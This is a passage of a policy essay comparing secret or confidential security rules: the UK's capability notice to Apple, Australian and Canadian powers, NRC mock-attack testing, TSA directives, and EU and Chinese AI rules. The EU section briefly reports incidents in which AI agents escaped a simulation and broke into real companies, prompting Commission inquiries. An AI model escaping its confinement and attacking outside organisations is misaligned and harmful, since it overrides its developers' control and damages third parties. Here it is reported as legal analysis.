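Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to switch it off. This optional feature gives only the user the keys to most iCloud data, including device backups, photos and notes. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order as Britons Lose Access* explains that without it Apple holds the keys and can hand over readable data in response to a legal demand. Apple's messaging and video-call services kept their end-to-end encryption. Apple could not mention a notice, but it said it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and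 never would.

Withdrawing the feature in Britain would not have satisfied the notice that the newspapers described. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reported on a tribunal document from August 2025, which described duties that applied to iCloud users worldwide and covered ordinary iCloud storage as well as the encrypted feature. These were "assumed facts", which both sides agreed to treat as true for the sake of argument. This let the tribunal plan a public hearing on the law without making the government confirm anything. But a ruling on assumed facts may not settle whether the real notice is lawful.

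Apple challenged the notice in the tribunal early in 2025. The Home Office wanted to keep everything about the case secret, including the existence of the hearing. The judges replied that complete secrecy would be "a truly extraordinary step" and listed the hearing publicly without naming the parties. Ten media organisations, several campaign groups and five members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal to argue for openness.

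In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), issued on 7 April, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused to hide the "bare details" of the case, namely who the parties were and that it concerned capability notices. The test strongly favoured the government, because the judges had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger to national security unless it was irrational or contained some other legal error. They still rejected that view. Their detailed reasons are in a private judgment, so outsiders can't tell which error they found. The judges were also careful not to say whether Apple had received a notice.

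### The second notice and the November ruling

The dispute became diplomatic because the notice reportedly covered Americans' data. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door". On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the tribunal also refused to let Privacy International and another campaign group, Liberty, see the terms of any revised notice. The two groups' own case continued.

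People outside the litigation had even less success. In February, the ICO, which regulates freedom of information, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about the notice. The ICO relied on an exemption for information connected with the security agencies, which applies whether or not disclosure would do any harm.

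Apple filed a new claim in July 2026, and the tribunal held a hearing on 17 September to decide how much of the case could be public. Everyone attended the first of the hearing's three stages, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple had to leave for the third. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. Outside advocates play a similar role in the American surveillance court, but Apple also had the advantage of knowing what was in the notice.

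The Home Secretary's main argument was that officials must consistently refuse to confirm or deny that any notice exists. Such a policy makes sense because if the government denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, criminals could infer from its silence which services to avoid. But the policy works only if officials follow it, and the evidence suggested that they hadn't. Newspapers had repeatedly attributed their reports to government officials. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but it gave the judges no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any damage, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out.

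The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment (2026) also describes a letter from Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson. They wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President, the Attorney General and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Britain was therefore deciding which branch of the US government could learn about an order to an American company.

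On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would damage national security, and it confirmed that Apple had received a notice. According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings, and remarked that people could learn of the notice by asking Google's chatbot.

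The ruling is a significant defeat for the Home Office, but its reasoning would be much less help to a company whose notice had never leaked. Apple won largely because officials had talked to journalists and the case had become an international dispute. A small software company with a similar notice would probably have neither advantage.

The notice's contents are still secret. The judges accepted that publishing all of the material would harm national security, but they will decide later whether some details can be published. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. The tribunal can decide the first two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public: whether a notice can cover interception outside Britain, and whether ministers can use notices to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.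 If Apple wins on the second point, ministers may lose the power to use any notice to restrict encryption.

As far as anyone outside knows, the notice remains in force, and British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection, as TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* notes. After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Even if true, this does not explain why the existing help was insufficient.

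### Australia and Canada

Australia adopted a version of the British system in its Assistance and Access Act 2018. The Attorney-General can give a company a technical capability notice that requires it to build a new means of helping the police or intelligence agencies. The communications minister must agree, but no judge has to. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended that an independent body approve the notices instead.

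Unlike the British Act, the Australian Act forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from repairing one. A company can ask a technical expert and a retired judge to assess whether a proposed notice would break this rule. The Attorney-General must consider their report but need not follow it. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission faces up to five years in prison, but a company may publish the total number of notices it has received over a period of at least six months.

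Canada's proposal concerns the security of telecom networks rather than surveillance. Under Bill C-8, which the government introduced in June 2025, the cabinet could ban operators from using a named supplier's products, and the industry minister could order an operator to do almost anything necessary to protect its network. An order could also forbid the operator to reveal that it exists. The government would have to notify two review bodies, one of parliamentarians and one of independent experts, within 90 days of each secret order. This is a useful check, and the British Act doesn't require it for individual notices. An operator could also ask the Federal Court to review an order, but the judge could rely on evidence the operator isn't allowed to see.

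### Whether these powers could reach an AI developer

The British Act's definition of "telecommunications operator" includes anyone who offers people in Britain a service that helps them create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and "communication" includes signals between a person and a machine. A company whose chatbot stores its users' conversations probably fits this definition. If so, a capability notice could require the company to keep those conversations in a form that it could hand over under a warrant. This would matter most to a developer that wanted to encrypt the conversations so that even it could not read them.

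A capability notice could not require a developer to submit a new model for safety testing, because it can only require capabilities that help officials carry out a warrant or other surveillance authorisation. A national security notice might, because it can require an operator to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service work more effectively. A minister could argue that GCHQ needs early access to a model with advanced hacking skills. If that argument succeeded, something like the AI Security Institute's voluntary testing would become a secret legal duty. But the argument would stretch a law about telecommunications, and a judicial commissioner might reject it. National security notices are also limited to operators in the United Kingdom, so an American developer could argue that having a London office was not enough to make it subject to one.

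Australia's wording is clearer. The 2018 Act covers anyone who provides an electronic service to users in Australia, as well as companies that develop software for such services, so it very likely covers a popular chatbot. Australian notices must also relate to the work of the police and intelligence agencies, so they are poorly suited to general safety rules.

Canada's Bill C-8 applies to telecom operators, not ordinary AI developers. However, the cabinet could secretly order operators to stop using a developer's products, and the developer might lose those customers without learning why. Bill C-2, another Canadian bill from June 2025, contained a surveillance power over "electronic service providers", a term broad enough to include AI developers.

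There is no public evidence that any of these governments has used these powers to impose a requirement on an AI model. The notice to Apple reportedly concerns stored data, not the company's AI features. But the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a developer that received a British notice could not disclose it without the Home Secretary's permission.

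## Confidential security rules for nuclear plants, airlines and pipelines

Surveillance orders in Britain and the United States usually go to one company at a time, often with a ban on mentioning them. Nuclear plants, airlines and pipeline companies also follow rules that the public can't read, but people generally know that the rules exist, who wrote them and which companies must follow them. Most of the rules fall into two categories of protected information below the classified level, which company employees can read without a security clearance.

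### The attack a nuclear plant must be able to repel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, decides which attack guards must be able to defeat, since they can't prepare for every imaginable one. It calls this attack the "design basis threat". Power plants must protect against sabotage that could release radiation, and two factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also protect against theft.

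The public part of the rule is a regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, available online in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. It describes attackers who are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and possibly helped by an employee. They may come in several groups, by land or water, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicle bombs, and they may attack the plant's computers. The regulation does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs, which are in confidential guidance. A plant needs these details to decide how many guards to hire and where to put its barriers.

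The case for keeping the numbers secret is strong. If attackers learned that every plant had to be able to defeat eight people, for example, they could bring twelve. But the plants know the numbers, whereas an AI developer may never learn what score makes its model a covered frontier model.

The NRC protects the details as "safeguards information", a category in the Atomic Energy Act that is separate from Restricted Data. Employees and contractors may read it if they need it for their work and pass a background check, which includes sending their fingerprints to the FBI. People who live near a plant do not have access. The protection has no fixed end date and lasts as long as the information meets the legal criteria.

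### Mock attacks

The NRC began testing plants with mock attacks in 1991 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Since 2005, a statute has required these tests at least once every three years. The tests must imitate the design basis threat as closely as practicable, and the NRC must limit any conflict of interest that could influence the result (King, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, 2026).

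The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the tests worked in 2025. Inspectors first toured the plant, counted its defenders and played out attacks on a model of the site. They then designed attacks aimed at weaknesses in the plant's defences, with advice from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command.

A mock adversary force carried out these attacks, using electronic equipment instead of live weapons. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool that holds spent fuel. One team of guards tried to stop them while another protected the plant from any real intruders.

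In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, which included 33 completed exercises. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers "destroy" some but not all of the equipment they need to destroy. Between 2018 and 2025 the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

The NRC rated all eight failures as having "very low" security significance. That seems lenient for exercises in which a plant did not show that it could carry out its defence plan, although King notes that simulations and time-outs can skew the results.

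The public report does not name the plants that failed or describe their weaknesses. Congress receives a fuller, confidential version. Outsiders can therefore follow the national failure rate, but people living near a plant can't tell whether it failed.

The report also shows that the NRC found 64 problems in 2025, 48 percent fewer than the year before, but the decline may partly reflect less searching. A government shutdown interrupted inspections for six weeks, and from June inspectors examined only the minimum number of samples. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections of all kinds that year, compared with the 184 that Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) reported for 2023.

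Two-thirds of the problems at power plants concerned cybersecurity. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found that the guidance for cybersecurity inspections lacks clarity.

### The orders after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC tightened security through emergency orders that the public could not read, issued in February 2002, January 2003 and April 2003. The April 2003 orders changed the design basis threat. NRC (2003) announced the change in a news release, so the public knew that the design basis threat had changed but not what the new one was.

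The consumer group Public Citizen and a Californian group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged the NRC in court, objecting that it had revised a published regulation without notifying the public or inviting comments (Public Citizen, 2003). The NRC asked the court to dismiss the case because the groups had not first requested a hearing before the agency, as the orders allowed (Cordes, 2003, *Litigation Report*).

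The court never decided who was right. Public Citizen credited a court order with restoring the public's right to comment in *Public Interest Groups' Court Case Forces Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2004), but later explained that the case had become moot because the NRC had agreed to make the rule publicly.

The unanswered question matters for AI because identical private letters to every frontier developer would look much more like a general rule than the single letter to Anthropic did. The developers could use Public Citizen's argument, though export-control law would make it harder to get a court to hear it.

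The NRC proposed a public version of the 2003 orders in 2005 and finished it in March 2007. The final rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, applied similar requirements to the industry generally. The numbers stayed confidential, but people could now argue about the kinds of attack the rule covered. They mostly argued about aircraft, which the NRC had left out.

### What the judges could decide in public

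The two groups sued again over aircraft. New York State joined the suit and California supported it. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for the NRC.

The judges could settle most of the dispute without discussing any secret numbers. The NRC had said the design basis threat covers only attacks that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The court found this consistent with the agency's earlier decisions, since guards can fight people who arrive in a truck but can't shoot down an airliner. Congress had also told the NRC to consider twelve factors, including air attacks. The court held that the agency had done so and did not have to include each factor in the rule.

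The groups also complained that the NRC had relied on information they couldn't see. All three judges rejected this complaint. An agency normally has to disclose the facts behind a rule, but the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the NRC to withhold safeguards information.

Judge Sidney Thomas nonetheless dissented because of how the NRC had used its confidential evidence. The agency said detailed studies of particular plants had confirmed that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radiation. Thomas replied that this contradicted the "unanimous findings" of the studies in the court's record, including some the NRC had commissioned. One study warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown".

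The majority found the NRC's conclusion plausible. The agency may have been right, since the confidential studies were more recent and covered individual plants. But neighbours who had read only the public evidence had good reason to worry, and the ruling gave them no way to check the evidence the agency relied on. Officials overseeing AI could likewise use a classified evaluation to dismiss published results.

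The public argument over aircraft still had some effect. In February 2009 the NRC announced a rule requiring companies that apply to build new reactors to assess how well their designs would withstand being hit by a large commercial aircraft.

### The industry's influence on the test

"Reasonably be expected" is a flexible standard, and the companies that pay for the guards have an interest in keeping it low. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised its definition of the threat. GAO found the process generally logical, but the NRC's staff had dropped some weapons from the draft after the industry objected. GAO thought this made it look as if the NRC had based the definition on what companies considered feasible to defend against rather than on what terrorists might do.

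The industry also had a long history of objecting to the mock attacks. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that guards had failed to stop the attackers at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the plants had strengthened their security beforehand. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so that summer. It restored the programme after some of its staff took their objections to the press.

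Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for decades, nevertheless credits the tests with improving security. He puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10 percent of plants a year, down from 47 percent in the 1990s. The two figures come from different programmes, so the guards may have improved by more or less than the difference between them.

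The companies will soon have more control over the tests. On 2 April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided that after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the agency will observe one exercise that the plant conducts itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's staff had recommended that the agency keep conducting the exercises, and King had warned that giving plants a larger role in designing their own tests might make oversight seem less direct.

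Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious". The statute requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that "include" mock attacks, so the agency could argue that evaluating an exercise someone else runs meets this requirement. It may find it harder to show that it is meeting its duty to limit conflicts of interest, because a plant that designs its own test has an obvious conflict. The commissioners told the staff to present a transition plan by June 2028 and to adjust oversight promptly if safety declines significantly.

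They also approved a new way of describing results, meant to encourage plants to learn from their mistakes. King had proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" because they encouraged a "win or lose" attitude. He acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would need a new format, since it would have no formal outcomes to list. The public would lose its simplest measure of whether the secret rule works.

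Another planned change would limit how difficult the attacks can be. The industry is developing a scoring system that caps the number of threat characteristics in a single exercise, and the NRC's staff will evaluate it before use. A working group of government security officials recommended adapting a similar Department of Energy system for the NRC. The cap might prevent absurdly complicated scenarios, but King recognised that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat.

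In June the commissioners also proposed changing the security rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and let some plants rely on the police. It would also cut required tactical drills from four a year to two. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years.

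The proposal would also let plants choose a new security goal of keeping radiation doses below a set limit. Lyman objects that guards could then fail to prevent a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The NRC argues that the goal would suit reactors without conventional cores, and that existing plants would meet it by continuing to prevent serious damage to their cores.

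Lyman could make these criticisms in detail because the NRC published the proposal and the staff's reasoning. The commissioners still overruled their staff, but anyone could compare the staff's position with the commissioners' decision. Nobody outside the government can do the same for the AI framework.

### Sensitive security information

Transport has its own category, called "sensitive security information". In 1974, Congress let aviation officials withhold such material. After the September 2001 attacks, it gave the power to the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and later extended the power to other kinds of transport.

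The TSA can protect information if disclosing it would harm transport security. Its regulations list the main types, including security plans, vulnerability assessments, and the directives it sends to airlines. Airline and airport staff can read what they need for their security work, but they must not show it to passengers. An airline that can't carry out a directive can propose another way to achieve the same thing.

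Congress has put limits on this secrecy that it has not put on the AI framework. Officials may not use the label for purposes that Executive Order 13526 rules out for classification, such as preventing embarrassment. A 2006 law opens most material more than three years old to release on request, unless the material is still in use or the department explains why it must stay protected. It also lets a party to a civil lawsuit see protected material if the party has a substantial need and passes a background check, though a judge can refuse if access would endanger the country.

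The limits do not always work. In 2005 GAO found that the TSA lacked clear procedures for deciding which information to protect. In 2014 a House committee's investigators reported that officials had withheld some information to keep it from the public and had released other information against the advice of the TSA's specialists.

The TSA used such a label against Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. In 2003 the agency warned marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then shortly afterwards planned to remove them from certain long flights to save on hotel bills. MacLean told a reporter about the plan, and the TSA abandoned it after members of Congress objected. The TSA later fired him for disclosing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that he could claim protection as a whistleblower, because the ban on disclosure came from the TSA's regulations and not from a statute.

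### A traveller challenges an unpublished rule

On 4 July 2002 John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried to fly from California to Washington without showing identification. At Oakland airport, one Southwest Airlines employee told him he could go through extra screening instead, but another refused to let him board. At San Francisco airport, United Airlines staff told him to show identification or accept a more thorough search, and he refused both. Nobody would show him the rule requiring identification, and he alleged that such rules changed as often as weekly and differed between airports.

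Gilmore sued. In the trial court, the government would not confirm that a written order existed. It later acknowledged the identification policy but kept the text secret. It gave the directive under seal to the appeal judges, who read it in private, without Gilmore or his lawyers.

In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit upheld the policy. The court read the directive and confirmed that passengers could either show identification or undergo the more thorough search. Gilmore argued that secrecy made the rule impossibly vague and denied him due process. The court rejected this argument because he faced no criminal penalty and airline staff had told him how to comply. It also held that he had no right to the most convenient form of travel, and that the request for identification was not an unreasonable search or seizure because he was free to leave. The Supreme Court declined to hear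 the case in 2007.

The ruling confirmed that the rule existed and gave travellers its general meaning, which was more than Gilmore had got from the airlines. This is an advantage of private review by a judge. But Gilmore's lawyers, like Yahoo's, could not point out an exception or an ambiguity in a text they had never seen. The judges also treated the airline staff's explanation as adequate notice, although the staff at Oakland had contradicted each other.

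Officials could tell an AI developer what to do, keep the document secret and cite *Gilmore* to argue that they had given enough notice. That argument would be much weaker if the developer faced prison for disobeying, as Anthropic potentially did under the export-control letter. It would fail if officials told the developer only that its model was covered, because Gilmore at least knew what he had to do to board the plane.

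### The pipeline directives of 2021 and 2022

In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and many petrol stations ran dry. Until then, the TSA had relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines.

Within three weeks the TSA ordered the most important operators to report cyber incidents within twelve hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. This directive was public. A second, in July, was much more demanding, and the TSA withheld its text as sensitive security information. The government said that operators had to take specific steps against ransomware and other known threats, write a recovery plan and review the design of their systems, but it did not disclose the steps or the deadlines.

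The TSA used a statute that lets it skip public comment when transport security needs immediate action. A directive issued this way lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it. The board announced in the Federal Register that it had ratified both directives. The pipeline operators therefore had some protection that Anthropic lacked when it received its export-control letter, because the directives needed approval from outside the issuing agency to stay in force.

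Operators objected that the second directive was too rigid and that they had too little time to comment on it. Many of its requirements seemed better suited to office computers than to the equipment that controls valves and pumps. An office can install a software update overnight, for example, but a pipeline may have to stop pumping first, and a faulty update could be dangerous. The secrecy made these objections harder to assess, because independent engineers couldn't read the requirements and judge whether the companies were right or just avoiding an expense.

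The TSA replaced the directive in July 2022 and published the new version. It set four main outcomes:

- An attack on an operator's office network should not stop the pipeline from running safely.
- Only authorised people should have access to critical systems.
- The operator should monitor its systems and detect attacks.
- The operator should install security updates promptly, giving priority to the most serious risks.

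Each operator writes a plan for achieving these outcomes, and once the TSA approves the plan, it can enforce it. The operator must also test its defences regularly. The public can now read the general rule, but the plans are still confidential because they contain details of each pipeline's defences that would help an attacker.

This approach makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can easily check whether a company changed its passwords by a certain date, but needs much more skill to judge whether its network is adequately separated. A company might also persuade the TSA to accept a weak plan without outsiders knowing. Still, the 2022 directive is evidence that a security rule can be useful without being entirely secret. In November 2024 the TSA proposed turning the directives into a permanent regulation and invited public comment.

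### Why the AI framework is harder to check

Each of the three industries has a statute that its secret rules can be checked against. In the aircraft case, the judges could ask whether the NRC had considered the twelve factors Congress listed. In *Gilmore*, the judges could review the directive because Congress had provided for appeals against TSA orders. No statute sets standards for the AI framework, and to challenge it in court, a developer would first have to convince a judge that a voluntary review was an order.

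It also helps to know whom the rules bind. The list of licensed nuclear plants is public, so anyone can work out how many the NRC should be testing and notice if it skips some. Without a similar list for the AI reviews, outsiders can't calculate what share of frontier models the government has reviewed or tell whether it treats some companies more gently.

The nuclear tests are also easier to compare. A plant stays in the same place for decades and faces roughly the same threat in each three-year cycle, and the mock attackers either reach their target or don't. An AI developer may release several models in a year. A hacking benchmark may become too easy within months, so officials will have to keep changing it, and a change in scores might then come from the models or from the test. Officials could still copy the division in 10 CFR 73.1 by publishing the kinds of hacking that concern them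 while keeping the exact tasks and the threshold secret.

A permanent regulator makes it possible to track a rule over time. The NRC has inspectors stationed at plants, an inspector general who audits its work and a legal duty to report to Congress every year. But a permanent regulator isn't necessarily independent. The 2026 cuts followed an executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens", and the agency was about to stop running the tests that had made it unusually easy to check.

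A regulator also needs enough people. By 2018, the TSA had been responsible for pipeline security for well over a decade. GAO found that year that the TSA's pipeline staff had shrunk from 14 people in 2013 to one in 2014. It also found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems the TSA considered most critical had reported having no critical facilities.

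## AI rules in the EU and China: what is published and what is not

The European Union and China have published rules that bind AI developers directly. The United States has no comparable federal law, although California and New York have passed their own laws. The EU publishes the duties it places on companies but keeps the evidence they submit confidential. China also publishes its main rules, but officials give companies further instructions in private.

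### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can work out before training ends whether its model will cross this threshold, which it can't do with the NSA's classified benchmark. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but may argue that the model is safer than its training compute suggests.

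Article 55, which Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces, requires the company to do four things:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
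- protect the model and the computers it runs on.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, unless they follow an EU-approved technical standard. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework explaining how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each new model, it then writes a Model Report with its test results and why it thinks the model is safe enough to release. The report must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. In most cases the company must also let independent evaluators test the model. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale,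 but the company doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. The EU therefore has no equivalent of the American thirty-day review.

The Code lets a company redact a Model Report where a national security law requires the redaction. An American developer could use this provision to withhold its score on the NSA's benchmark, so US secrecy rules may limit what EU regulators know.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. It must report by the deadline even if some details are missing.

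The AI Office knows much less about models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly has the company's general framework and any incident reports. Companies also decide for themselves whether a change to a model is big enough to require a new assessment.

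### What stays confidential

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to protect trade secrets (including source code), national security interests and classified information. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Companies send their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform.

The public can read the Act, the Code and the Commission's guidelines. Each provider must publish a summary of the content used to train its model, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Companies that signed the Code must also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards, which gives them a lot of influence over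 how much the public learns about their tests.

Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for its documents under a 2001 regulation that works somewhat like FOIA. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In competition cases, the EU courts have let the Commission presume that the whole investigation file is confidential, and it would probably claim the same presumption for AI investigations. A requester who is refused can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

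A rival company sees little more than the public does. But a company that builds its own product on someone else's model has a right to some technical documentation, and it can file a formal complaint if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. The AI Office also takes reports from whistleblowers, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says the office keeps them confidential.

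### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. In March, an official had said that larger providers were hesitant to share information, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

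Some of the requests concerned safety, including security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Others concerned copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty had received the copyright questions.

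Mätzler notes that each request was titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading, because companies can ignore a "simple" request about some other AI products but not one about general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, which covers those models, the provider "shall supply the information requested". A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

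A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Commission confirmed that it had sent more than 30 requests but at first named no companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The recipients were therefore secret for several weeks, although the law was public. Article 91 does not stop a company from announcing that it has received a request.

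Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent the companies guidelines on how to carry out an external evaluation. If the Commission has not published them, they are the closest thing in the EU system to a secret text. A small developer that received no request would want to read them before hiring an evaluator.

The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It may struggle to check many models, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). However, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office.

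### Does the Act cover the summer's break-ins?

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

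Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The companies' best argument is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that Article 2(8) does not exempt tests "in real world conditions". The agents attacked real companies, but their developers had meant to confine them to a simulation, so a court would have to decide whether an escape from a simulation counts as a real-world test. The Commission has an easier case over models that were already on the market.

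### National security and the EU courts

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a model on general sale if an army also uses it. But the Act does not change each country's responsibility for national security, so a French or German intelligence agency could agree on secret tests with a developer without having to tell the AI Office.

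A national government that ordered such tests might still be bound by EU law. In 2020, the Court of Justice ruled against the bulk collection of phone data. Governments had argued that the relevant directive excluded national security, but the court held that this exclusion covered what states do themselves, not duties they impose on companies. A developer could rely on the same reasoning, but it would first have to find an EU law that the order broke. The AI Act's own exclusion would be harder to overcome, because it applies no matter who carries out the activity.

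A company facing a fine under the AI Act has far stronger rights than Anthropic had under the export-control letter. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. The procedural rules on EUR-Lex also recognise a right of access to the case file. An earlier draft of the rules gave companies at least 14 days to reply and limited replies to 50 pages, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

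The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. The judges can also change the amount of a fine, and may increase it, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

It is less clear whether a company can challenge a request for information before any fine. In competition law, a company can't challenge a simple request because it doesn't have to answer one. Article 91 does require an answer, so a provider has a good argument that it can sue, but no court appears to have decided this.

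If the Commission relied on classified evidence, the provider could cite *Commission v Kadi* (2013), in which a Saudi businessman challenged sanctions against him. The Court of Justice held that when officials withhold evidence from a party for security reasons, judges must examine whether the secrecy is justified, and must decide the case without any evidence that officials won't show them. In the United States, by contrast, the state secrets privilege can end a case.

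### China's published rules

China regulates chatbots mainly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. It had published a draft for comment in April, and the final rules were milder. For example, they exempt AI that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public in China.

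A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC before it launches a service that could influence public opinion. In practice this includes any chatbot for the general public. Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't legally launch until they accept it. The CAC publishes the names of the services that have passed, and 302 had passed by the end of 2024.

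The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, tells companies what to check. It lists 31 risks in five categories. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A technical document from February 2024, on which the standard is based, set these pass rates:

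| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

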